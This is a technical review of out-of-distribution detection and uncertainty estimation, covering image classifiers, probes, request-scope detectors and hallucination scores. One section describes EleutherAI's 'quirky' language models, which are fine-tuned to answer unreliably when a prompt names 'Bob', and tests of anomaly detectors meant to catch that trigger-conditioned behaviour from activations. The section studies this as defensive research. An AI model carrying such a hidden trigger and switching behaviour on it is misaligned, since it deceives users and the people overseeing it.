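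Toure and Stephens made a similar comparison in February 2026 using the sum of their per-class scores, which approximates the mutual information. They tested it with Fashion-MNIST as ID and handwritten Japanese characters as OOD, and on hospital records, where they gave data on newborns to a model trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients.

On the images, the sum had an AUROC of 0.735 (standard deviation 0.009 over five runs), against 0.724 for mutual information. On the hospital records, the sum had an AUROC of 0.815 (standard deviation 0.017), against 0.802. Given this variation between runs, the gains are small. When Toure and Stephens replaced their Bayesian network with a deep ensemble, the sum and mutual information were practically tied on the hospital records, at 0.753 and 0.752. Changing how they approximated the distribution over predictors thus lowered the AUROC of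 mutual information by 0.050, about four times the difference between the two measures with the Bayesian network. They present these results as a comparison of scores computed from the same predictions, and explicitly don't claim that any of the scores is a reliable detector in general.

Scoring each class separately adds some information. On the hospital records, the survival score was 2.15 times as high for newborns as for the familiar patients, while the death score was only 1.30 times as high. The death score alone gave an AUROC of 0.740. Watching only that score would be the wrong choice for detecting this shift, even for someone who cares most about missed deaths.

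A larger average rise in uncertainty doesn't guarantee better detection. Plain variance had the largest ratio of average scores between newborns and familiar patients (1.71) but the lowest AUROC of the three epistemic measures (0.778). A few very high scores can raise an average without making most of the OOD inputs stand out.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) proposes uncertainty measures for ordered labels, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent. Unlike entropy, these measures account for how far apart the possible labels are. On 23 tabular datasets, they were significantly better than the standard measures at detecting errors, but only competitive at detecting OOD inputs.

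### Label noise and frozen backbones

Toure and Stephens also tested, without OOD data, how well the estimates separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, which adds aleatoric uncertainty without changing the images. They then divided the percentage rise in the average epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the average aleatoric estimate. A ratio of 0 would mean that label noise does not change the epistemic estimate, and a ratio of 1 would mean that both estimates rise by the same percentage.

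For Toure and Stephens's main type of Bayesian network, trained end to end, the ratio never exceeded 0.05, though two other types trained the same way reached about 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. With a frozen ResNet and a Bayesian output layer, which is very close to a probe, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.97 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the high correlations in the earlier benchmark reflect how the networks were trained as much as the decomposition formula.

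I expect training to be only part of the explanation, since Mucsányi and colleagues trained most of their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and still found correlations of at least 0.93 for eleven methods.

The two studies also measure different things. One measures whether the two estimates rank images in the same order, and the other measures whether the average epistemic estimate changes when the training labels are noisy. A network could easily pass the second test and fail the first. The comparison with the frozen backbone also confounds training with architecture, because the network trained end to end was a small convolutional one.

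Some rise in the epistemic estimate under label noise may be correct, since a model learns less from noisy labels than from clean ones. But a ratio near 2 means the epistemic estimate rose proportionally twice as much as the aleatoric one, which is hard to justify when only the labels changed. If a probe is fitted to labels of mixed quality, its epistemic estimate is likely to pick up some of the noise.

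### Components that hardly correlate

*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) reports almost complete separation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates, with a correlation of 0.048 over 21,324 detections. Both estimates were computed from a frozen encoder's representations of objects detected in MOT17, a set of videos for testing object tracking.

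Their epistemic estimate combines three signs of unfamiliarity: few close neighbours among the reference representations, neighbours that vary in only a few directions, and representations that change abruptly from one layer to the next. Their aleatoric estimate is a regularised Mahalanobis distance from the average representation. Barkley and colleagues use essentially the same label-free score to detect OOD inputs, and Mucsányi and colleagues recommend Mahalanobis distance as the epistemic estimate to pair with an aleatoric one.

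Kumar and colleagues argue that blur and occlusion push a representation away from the overall average, while gaps in the model's knowledge show up in the local neighbourhood. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.48 between the Mahalanobis distance and detection error on one video. But unfamiliar objects can also cause errors, so the correlation doesn't establish that the distance measures ambiguity. A sparrow far from all the dogs and cats would have a high Mahalanobis distance, and their method would attribute that to a poor observation.

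The low correlation is also partly built in, because Kumar and colleagues chose the weights of the three epistemic signs to reduce it. The entropy decomposition can't be tuned this way, since both its parts follow from the same predictions. Still, the result shows that two scores from the same representations can carry different information. Kumar and colleagues make use of this by switching to a larger detector only when the epistemic score is high and the aleatoric score is low, and they report saving about 60% of the computation with a negligible loss of accuracy.

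### What follows from a high AUROC

A high AUROC shows that a score ranks one set of OOD inputs above one set of ID inputs. That may be enough for someone who expects that kind of unfamiliar input, but it is weak evidence about other kinds, as the Mahalanobis method's fall between severity two and severity four shows. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, even the ranking of methods by detection AUROC had a correlation of only 0.37 between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

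A high AUROC also doesn't show that the score measures uncertainty that more data would remove. (Li and colleagues go further and argue that uncertainty about labels is the wrong quantity for detection.) Adding training data is a more direct test. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on all of CIFAR-10 instead of 10%, its average epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as it should. But its aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, although the test images were no less ambiguous. With SWAG, which samples networks from a Gaussian fitted to the weights late in training, the epistemic estimate rose from 0.285 to 0.348 when the training data grew from 10% to 50%, before falling to 0.033.

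Active learning is another test of epistemic estimates, because labelling the inputs with the highest estimates should improve a model quickly if the estimates show where more data would help. In Hofman and colleagues' experiment on a synthetic tabular dataset, a deep ensemble had an average accuracy of 0.783 over the rounds of labelling when it chose examples by epistemic uncertainty, and 0.857 when it chose by total uncertainty. A single plain network with randomly chosen examples reached 0.875. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 0.843 with either kind of uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be at fault, rather than the principle of choosing examples by epistemic uncertainty. If so, the fault was not apparent from the ensemble's good detection results.

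Probes take so little time to fit that an experimenter could come close to measuring their true epistemic uncertainty. With 4,000 labelled photos of dogs and cats, they could fit 100 probes to 100 separate sets of 40 and record how much the predictions vary for a photo of a sparrow, a wolf or an unusual dog. A good epistemic estimate from any one set of 40 should be high when that variation is high and low when it is low. If all 100 probes classify the wolf as a dog, the estimate should therefore be low, even though a detection benchmark would count that as a miss.

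## Whether a classifier's features and uncertainty can reveal a new distribution

Li and colleagues argue that misses such as the wolf come from using a classifier trained only on ID data to detect OOD inputs, and that improving the score will not remove them.

A feature score, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's representation lies from in-distribution representations. An uncertainty score, such as the top probability, measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels. Neither score is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Training a classifier to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck, so a dog may get a truck-like representation and a confident label.

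A score that doesn't measure the right quantity can still be useful if it is usually higher for OOD inputs. Li and colleagues accept that these scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Their usefulness therefore depends largely on how often they fail and whether those failures can be fixed.

### The linear oracle

To measure how much information the representations contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD representations, then tested it on new ones. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no feature score could avoid.

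With two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the oracle could not clearly separate ID images from ImageNet-OOD, the hardest OOD set. Its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest DINOv2 network.

A score can exceed this limit, because the oracle is linear and many scores are not. Suppose dogs cluster tightly around 3 on a single axis, cats around −3 and birds around 0. A linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, since half of the ID data lie on each side of the birds, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates the birds perfectly. Linear classifiers usually do much better than this in a thousand dimensions, so the oracle is still a good guide, but a nonlinear oracle might recover some of the missing 5%.

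In a smaller experiment similar to the cat-dog example, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). Mahalanobis distance detected unseen dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The plot could hide a difference in another direction, but telling airplanes, cats and trucks apart hardly requires features that separate cats from dogs.

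### Finding the useful directions

A detector can miss a difference between ID and OOD data even if the representations contain it. Li and colleagues applied PCA to the ID and OOD representations together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which have to choose directions from ID data alone, gave these transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

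A calculation shows why extra directions make detection so much worse. Suppose the ID data are standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, and the OOD data differ only by a shift of four standard deviations in one of them. A detector that scores inputs by their position along that direction has an AUROC of 0.998. Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in every direction, so random variation in the other 1,023 mostly hides the shift, and the AUROC is about 0.60. Keeping only 32 directions, including the shifted one, raises it to about 0.88.

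The directions that help detection also depend on the OOD data. With one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of Textures and the iNaturalist plants much worse.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured a similar gap in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. The best ID-only score was 0.001 lower in AUROC than a supervised linear classifier when CIFAR-10 was ID and house numbers were OOD. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD data, and 0.287 in the worst case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised classifier used 77 measurements of how the network responds when some of its attention heads are switched off, while the distance scores used ordinary representations. In one setting, a distance score had a higher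 AUROC than the classifier.

Balachandran first reported that the gap widens as OOD data get closer to ID data, but retracted this after finding that the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035. The gap that Li and colleagues describe therefore seems real but usually modest, and hard to predict.

A very low AUROC can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. One of Balachandran's detectors scored 0.326 on a document collection because the supposedly OOD class, memos, was in the training data. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

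### Ambiguous ID images and confident mistakes

Uncertainty scores can fail by being high for ID inputs or low for OOD inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so high uncertainty about the label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

In the opposite failure, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Larger networks also have this problem. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the top-probability score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

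Some of their other examples are weaker. Uncertainty scores were close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but some Textures images contain in-distribution objects, such as the zebra in that class.

The text experiment has a similar problem. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on a dataset called Multi-NLI to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs from SNLI, FPR95 was at least 95%, no better than a random score. But SNLI uses the same three labels and differs mainly in that its sentences come from image captions. Under the rule that a shift in style doesn't make an input OOD, accepting these pairs was correct. The results on QNLI, which comes from a question-answering task, are better evidence of failure, with FPR95 between 83% and 88%.

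### Epistemic uncertainty as the ID data grow

Epistemic uncertainty excludes ambiguity in the label, so it seems to avoid the problem with ambiguous photographs. But Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as ID data accumulate. Unlimited ID data would determine a model's weights exactly, leaving no epistemic uncertainty about any input, including OOD inputs.

The simplest case is a model with one weight, y = wx + noise. The prior on w has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. Every training input is 1 or −1.

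1. The precision of w, which is 1 divided by its variance, starts at 1. An observation at x_i adds x_i² to it, which is 1 for every training input here.
2. After n observations, the precision is 1 + n, so the variance of w is 1/(1 + n).
3. The prediction wx therefore has variance x²/(1 + n). At x = 10, this is 100/(1 + n).

| Observations | Variance at x = 1 | Variance at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 |
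| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With 9,999 observations, the model's prediction at 10 has almost no uncertainty, although no training input is greater than 1. The model is built on the assumption that the same straight line holds everywhere, so data at −1 and 1 also determine the prediction at 10.

However, the variance at x = 10 is 100 times the variance at x = 1 in both rows. A detector that uses this variance alone, with a threshold set on current ID data, would work equally well with 9 observations or 9,999. More data would hurt a detector with a fixed threshold, or one that adds the noise variance to its score. With 9 observations, the total variance is 11 at x = 10 and 1.1 at x = 1, but with 9,999 these values fall to 1.01 and 1.0001.

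In their own experiment, Li and colleagues fitted a linear layer to a frozen ResNet-18's representations of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty in the layer's weights. As they added training data, that uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single trained layer. But they scored inputs by the top probability of the averaged prediction, which combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This score has to approach a single layer's top probability as the plausible layers converge, so the result doesn't show that the epistemic part alone would stop working.

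Still, the epistemic part can also fail to flag a distant input in classification. In the earlier Laplace example, 16% of the plausible probes classified a distant input differently from the rest, and the mutual information was about 0.44. With nine times as many observations, the logit's standard deviation falls to about a third. Only about 0.1% of the probes now differ from the rest, and the mutual information is 0.01. An ordinary dog on the dividing line has about the same mutual information if its logit has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the distant input no longer stands out.

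More data doesn't always make detection worse in practice. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied network size and the amount of training data, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, mutual information detected OOD images well when large networks had plenty of data. It did worse than chance for small networks with plenty of data, which fits the argument of Li and colleagues, but also for large networks with little data, which doesn't. In the latter case, epistemic uncertainty was unexpectedly low even on ID images. The amount of ID data alone therefore can't predict detection quality.

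### Where epistemic uncertainty survives

*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view to Li and colleagues. It cites results that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, so this uncertainty would be a natural score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that whether epistemic uncertainty is high far from the training data depends on the model's assumptions about unseen inputs. In their simplest counterexample, a model has only two hypotheses, which give different predictions for every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, however far it lies from the data.

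In a Gaussian process with a local kernel, by contrast, epistemic uncertainty does not fade everywhere as observations accumulate, because the variance returns to the prior level far from them. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the similarity between 10 and the nearest training input, 1, is exp(−40.5), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The variance at 10 therefore stays at essentially 1, however many observations there are at 1 and −1.

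Local kernels have costs, though. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link to density is likely to weaken badly as the number of dimensions grows, and probes often work with about a thousand. A local kernel also can't extrapolate. On data with a repeating pattern, it had a test error of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for a kernel that assumes repetition. The periodic kernel predicted better because it applied the pattern beyond the data, which also made it confident there. (The errors varied a lot between runs.)

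Common neural networks don't behave like local kernels by default. D'Angelo and Henning studied very wide networks with the usual ReLU activation, where uncertainty can be calculated exactly, and trained them to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. One picture of clothing had much lower epistemic uncertainty than one of the in-distribution test digits.

A linear probe also stays uncertain along directions that are absent from the training data. Suppose the one-weight model gains a second input and a second weight, and the second input is 0 in all the training data. The variance at (10, 0) is still 100/(1 + n), but at (0, 10) it is 100 for any n, because the data provide no information about the second weight.

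*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for neural networks. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights on them have no effect on the training predictions. These weights keep their prior distribution, however many digits the network is trained on. The same happens whenever the training inputs have no component along some direction.

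Izmailov and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because noise in those pixels passes through essentially random weights and spoils the prediction. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, averaging over plausible networks was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single network trained in the ordinary way. The same random weights help detection, because they make the plausible networks disagree. A model can therefore flag a blurred photograph of a dog partly because these weights make it worse at recognising the dog.

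### What this means for the cosine kernel

The cosine kernel in Gaussian process probes describes linear probes on rescaled representations, so it is not local. It preserves variance in directions without observations, but not at points far from the observations in directions that have them.

In the one-dimensional example, the kernel appends a 1 to each input, so the training inputs at 1 and −1 point in the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles and together span the two-dimensional space. If half the observations are positive examples at 1 and the other half are negative examples at −1, the latent variance is the same for every input. With the settings used by Wang and colleagues, it is 0.43 for 10 observations and 0.0005 for 10,000. The variance therefore doesn't distinguish the input at 10 from the training inputs, whereas the ordinary linear model correctly ranks it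 as less familiar.

In higher dimensions, there may be directions that the observations never reach. Suppose half the observations are positive and half negative, and all of them lie along one direction:

| Share of the query's squared length outside that direction | Latent variance, 40 observations | Latent variance, 4,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.0002 |
| 19% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
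| All | 4.80 | 4.80 |

If part of a sparrow's representation lies in a direction that no observation uses, that part keeps contributing to the score however many observations lie in other directions. The argument about fading uncertainty therefore applies least to Gaussian process probes with few observations and many dimensions.

With many thousands of observations, there may be no unused directions left. The latent variance then shrinks for every input, but the ranking of inputs stabilizes close to the ranking by Mahalanobis distance on the rescaled representations. At that point, the main concern is irrelevant directions rather than shrinking uncertainty.

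### Outlier exposure and an extra class

Li and colleagues also combined features with uncertainty by adding the normalised Mahalanobis and top-probability scores. This improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Adding the two scores can't help if an OOD input has both an ordinary representation and a confident prediction.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The classifier learns from labelled ID images as usual but also sees a set of outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for every class:

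loss = (usual loss on ID images) + α × (loss on outliers with equal target probabilities)

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, using the 597 ImageNet classes that *OpenOOD v1.5* provides as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes but, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, not on handwritten digits. Accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It fell by more than 10% on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections, which many users want a classifier to handle.

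*Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) gives a Bayesian justification for outlier exposure and for using aleatoric uncertainty in detection. This makes outlier exposure less ad hoc, but the user still has to choose suitable outliers.

With a frozen backbone, outlier exposure could change only the probe. A linear dog-versus-cat probe gives a probability of 0.5 only on its dividing plane, so training would have to move that plane towards the outliers, which might reduce accuracy on dogs and cats. Adding a third class, "anything else", avoids this conflict. Li and colleagues call it the most natural solution, provided that its training examples represent future OOD inputs.

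That condition is hard to meet. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for an extra "anything else" class, correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An extra class is therefore reasonable when the user knows roughly what will turn up, such as birds at a feeder camera meant for cats and dogs, but it offers little protection against unexpected inputs.

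### Generative models and likelihood ratios

A generative model estimates p(x), the density of the ID data, without using class labels. Li and colleagues point out that an input can have low density under the ID distribution without being likely to come from another distribution. For instance, suppose half the ID photographs show dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, split evenly among 10. If a model learns how common each breed is, dogs will look much more OOD than cats, although both are ID, because each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed.

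In a one-dimensional example, the ID data are Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data are Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean, and it flags inputs with low density. The best fit to the ID data has mean 0 and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the model then flags only large values.

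The example depends on knowing which side the OOD data will be on. If their mean were −2, the badly fitted model would score 0.079, while the well-fitted one would still score 0.855. So a well-fitted density model can be a sensible choice when the OOD data are unknown, even though it isn't the best detector for any particular kind.

The experiments with real images are more damaging. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance to a ResNet-50's representations of ImageNet, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. As the fit got steadily worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model trained to generate ImageNet images detected the iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy Textures images accurately despite never having trained on them.

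Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the principled score is a likelihood ratio, which compares the ID density with that of a second distribution representing the OOD data. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma and would fix the problem with dog breeds if the second distribution treated rare breeds the same way the ID density does. But choosing the second distribution again requires guessing what the OOD inputs will be like.

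Aldomà and colleagues tested how well their proposal, which combines the input's density with the label's predicted probability, could work. They mixed 80% CIFAR-10 images with 20% images of house numbers, removed the images with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results, and aleatoric uncertainty and the top probability did better. Weighting the predictions by the true input density gave the best results. Real detectors don't have the true density, so this is an upper limit on how well the method could work with an estimate.

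### Larger backbones

The argument that a classifier has no reason to learn what distinguishes OOD inputs applies best to networks trained only on the ID classes. With a broadly pretrained backbone, the 40 observations limit what a dog-versus-cat probe can learn but not what the representations contain.

In Li and colleagues' own results on ImageNet-OOD, moving from a ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2 lowered FPR95 from 83.2% to 56.2% with the top-probability score, and from 84.6% to 44.8% with the largest-logit score. They acknowledge the improvement but emphasise that the best of six scores was still consistently below the oracle, and that the oracle itself improved very slowly with scale. The later DINOv3 results also suggest that a strong backbone can make a simple score good enough for some uses, but they don't refute the claim about harder cases.

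The evidence is mixed on whether some of the gain comes from seeing the OOD classes in pretraining. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, although their ImageNet accuracy was hardly different. *In or Out?* found no such advantage for the OOD classes in its own tests that overlapped with the pretraining data.

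### Errors instead of novelty

Another reply is that users mostly care whether an answer is wrong, not where the input came from. Yang and colleagues note that some recent work takes this failure-detection view. Under it, some of Li and colleagues' examples look less like detector errors. An ImageNet photograph with several objects is ID, but a classifier that must choose one label may well choose the wrong one, so flagging the photograph can be useful. It would be equally reasonable to accept a pair of caption sentences that BART classifies correctly.

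Li and colleagues partly agree, but recommend choosing deliberately between detecting a shift and generalising across it, because a hospital would often prefer a model that works with a new scanner to one that only flags the scanner's images.

But the failure-detection view doesn't help with dogs that a network confidently classifies as trucks. The network has no correct label for those dogs, so they are both failures and new inputs, and the uncertainty scores don't detect them as either.

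A novelty score also can't reliably replace an error detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tested this with YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. OOD scores fitted only to images that YOLOv8 handled safely were barely better than the baseline at predicting its failures on ID images, because a familiar scene can still contain an object that the network misses. A predictor trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe results did much better. Those labels can come from the model's mistakes on ordinary ID data, whereas examples of an unknown future distribution are unavailable by definition.

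## Detection with probes on language-model activations

With language models, it is especially easy to confuse flagging new inputs with predicting mistakes, because the literature uses "out-of-distribution" in at least three kinds of experiment:

| Experiment | ID data | OOD data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar prompts | Requests the system should handle | Other requests | Whether a score is higher for OOD requests |
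| Wrong answers | No ID set; often a single question set | No OOD set | Whether a score borrowed from OOD detection is higher for wrong answers |
| Probe transfer | The dataset used to train the probe | A new dataset | Whether the probe's predictions are still accurate |

For example, if someone asks a bank's assistant for a poem and gets a good one, a detector of unfamiliar prompts should flag the request, but a detector of wrong answers should not.

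### Rejecting requests outside a service's scope

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a detector for services such as a shop's assistant, which should turn away a medical question before spending any computing on an answer. The detector uses the representation of the request's last token in a frozen language model. Building it takes three steps:

1. At every layer, fit a linear probe that separates ID requests from a set of example OOD requests.
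2. Keep the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on further requests from the same two sources.
3. Set the threshold using ID requests that played no part in the first two steps.

The third step uses conformal calibration, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. With 99 calibration requests, the score of a new ID request from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the 95th-lowest calibration score, the detector rejects the new request only when its score is among the top five, which happens with a probability of 5%.

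This guarantee doesn't cover how many OOD requests the detector catches. It also holds only on average over random choices of calibration requests, so a particular threshold can exceed the target false-alarm rate. In five tests with a 5% target, the actual rate ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%.

*SCOPE* adds a running test of whether the whole stream of requests has changed. The test keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and raises an alarm at 100. With the default settings, each rejection multiplies the score by about 6 and each acceptance by about 0.74, so three rejections in a row at the start trigger the alarm. If the detector rejects no more of the stream than the calibration allows, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. But the score grows on average only if the detector rejects more than about 15% of requests, so a stream with a rejection rate of 10%, twice the normal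 rate, would usually not trigger the alarm.

The next table compares the linear probe with Mahalanobis distance at the same layer. Banking77 contains bank customers' questions, sorted into 77 intents. "Rejected" is the share of OOD inputs that scored above the conformal threshold.

| ID data | OOD data | Probe AUROC | Probe rejected | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
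| Film reviews | Text from a translation dataset | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from Multi-NLI | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| CLINC150 travel requests | CLINC150 banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | The other 39 intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | Paraphrases with the same intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
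| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

In the second row, Mahalanobis distance has the higher AUROC but rejects none of the OOD inputs, so AUROC alone would have favoured a detector that is useless at this threshold. A detector can have a high AUROC and still reject none if most OOD inputs score higher than most newsgroup posts but all of them score lower than the highest-scoring 5% of posts.

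In the two Banking77 rows, Mahalanobis distance rejects all of the paraphrases, which the bank should answer, but only 18% of the requests with new intents. It is much more sensitive to wording than to what the customer wants, just as the image detectors in the ImageNet-OOD study were more sensitive to style than to new classes. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, so the distance may be detecting machine-written text rather than rewording.

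The linear probe's 0.45 on new intents seems inconsistent with a separate comparison in the same paper, where it scored 0.958 on Banking77 with Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The probe may do well only when the test requests resemble the OOD examples it was trained on. In the Banking77 comparison, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.671 and the top probability 0.468, but neither used OOD examples for training. The Qwen3 detectors of Barkley and colleagues didn't either, so their CLINC150 results are a better guide to how well a detector handles requests nobody anticipated.

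Reading a middle layer is cheap, at least. The linear probe raised the time for processing a request from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

### Easy questions as the definition of normal

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tests a subtler kind of detection, in which normal and anomalous prompts ask similar questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models fine-tuned to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow an unreliable rule if it mentions Bob. A prompt might ask whether Alice thinks a certain city has more than a million people. The aim is to detect from the activations when the model is answering as it does for Bob, without any prompts that mention Bob to learn from.

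The original detector used linear probes at every layer, fitted only to Alice's easy questions. It combined the probes' log-odds into one vector per question, fitted a Gaussian to these vectors, and used Mahalanobis distance as its score. It was tested on separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Since both groups are hard, a detector that measures only difficulty gets an AUROC of 0.5.

This detector averaged 0.95, but EleutherAI later pointed out that it could have succeeded by detecting the name alone. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character type. Four of the Alice-like names appear in the easy questions that define normal behaviour, and the test uses the other 12. Easy questions are below the 25th percentile of difficulty, and the hard test questions are above the 75th.

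With Mahalanobis distance on the activations, the average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Letting the detector also use unlabelled test questions raised the best averages to 0.936 and 0.791. This helps because Bob's single unusual way of answering adds variation to the test data. However, a detector that uses test data has to wait until many anomalies have occurred, so it can't catch the first one.

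Scores differed widely between question sets, which the averages don't show. On every arithmetic set, at least one detector scored 0.97 or higher with each model. On city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.909 with Mistral but 0.494 with Llama. In several of the failures, Llama had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned the difference on the population questions, however, so this doesn't explain the low score there.

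The SciQ set of school science questions shows a risk of using easy examples to define what is normal. Over 99% of the correct labels for its easy questions were "true", while over 99% of those for its hard test questions were "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions would therefore flag almost any hard question as unusual, regardless of who was answering. Detectors on this set averaged 0.524 with Mistral.

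Both language models had been trained on hard questions and on all the names, so Bob's prompts were new only to the detector. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree, so it can flag Bob even when his rule gives the right answer. It therefore detects unusual processing and would be a poor way to detect errors.

### Out-of-distribution scores as predictors of wrong answers

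Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, start by comparing a language model's hallucination to an image classifier making up an answer when it has to label an unknown animal. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination. Their experiments have no separate ID and OOD data, so AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer is scored as less certain than a random correct one.

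A language model chooses each token with what amounts to a linear classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. If z is the representation in the last layer before the logits, and token v has weights w_v and bias b_v, the token's logit is w_vᵀz + b_v. Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from image classification to this classifier. A higher value of either score means more certainty, the reverse of the convention used so far.

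The first score, NCI, measures how closely the representation points towards the weights of the top token, t:

NCI = (z − μ)ᵀw_t / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ should be the average representation in the training data, but for most language models that data is secret or too large to process. The researchers instead used the point where the logits vary least between tokens. For Llama 3.2 3B, which has no biases, this point is the origin, so NCI is the top logit divided by the norm of the representation.

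The second score, fDBD, measures how far the representation would have to move before another token c had the highest logit. That distance is at least the gap between the two logits divided by ‖w_t − w_c‖. If the logits are 20 and 18 and the two weight vectors are 4 apart, the bound is 0.5. The method divides this bound by ‖z − μ‖ and averages over the alternative tokens. Using only the 1,000 most likely alternatives worked slightly better than using the whole vocabulary (0.692 against 0.682 on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions), probably because irrelevant tokens are always far away and dilute the score.

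Both methods average their scores over all the tokens in an answer. The table also includes GSM8K and AQuA, two sets of mathematical problems. Perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen2.5 7B, CSQA | Qwen2.5, GSM8K | Qwen2.5, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
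| Best of the other baselines | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

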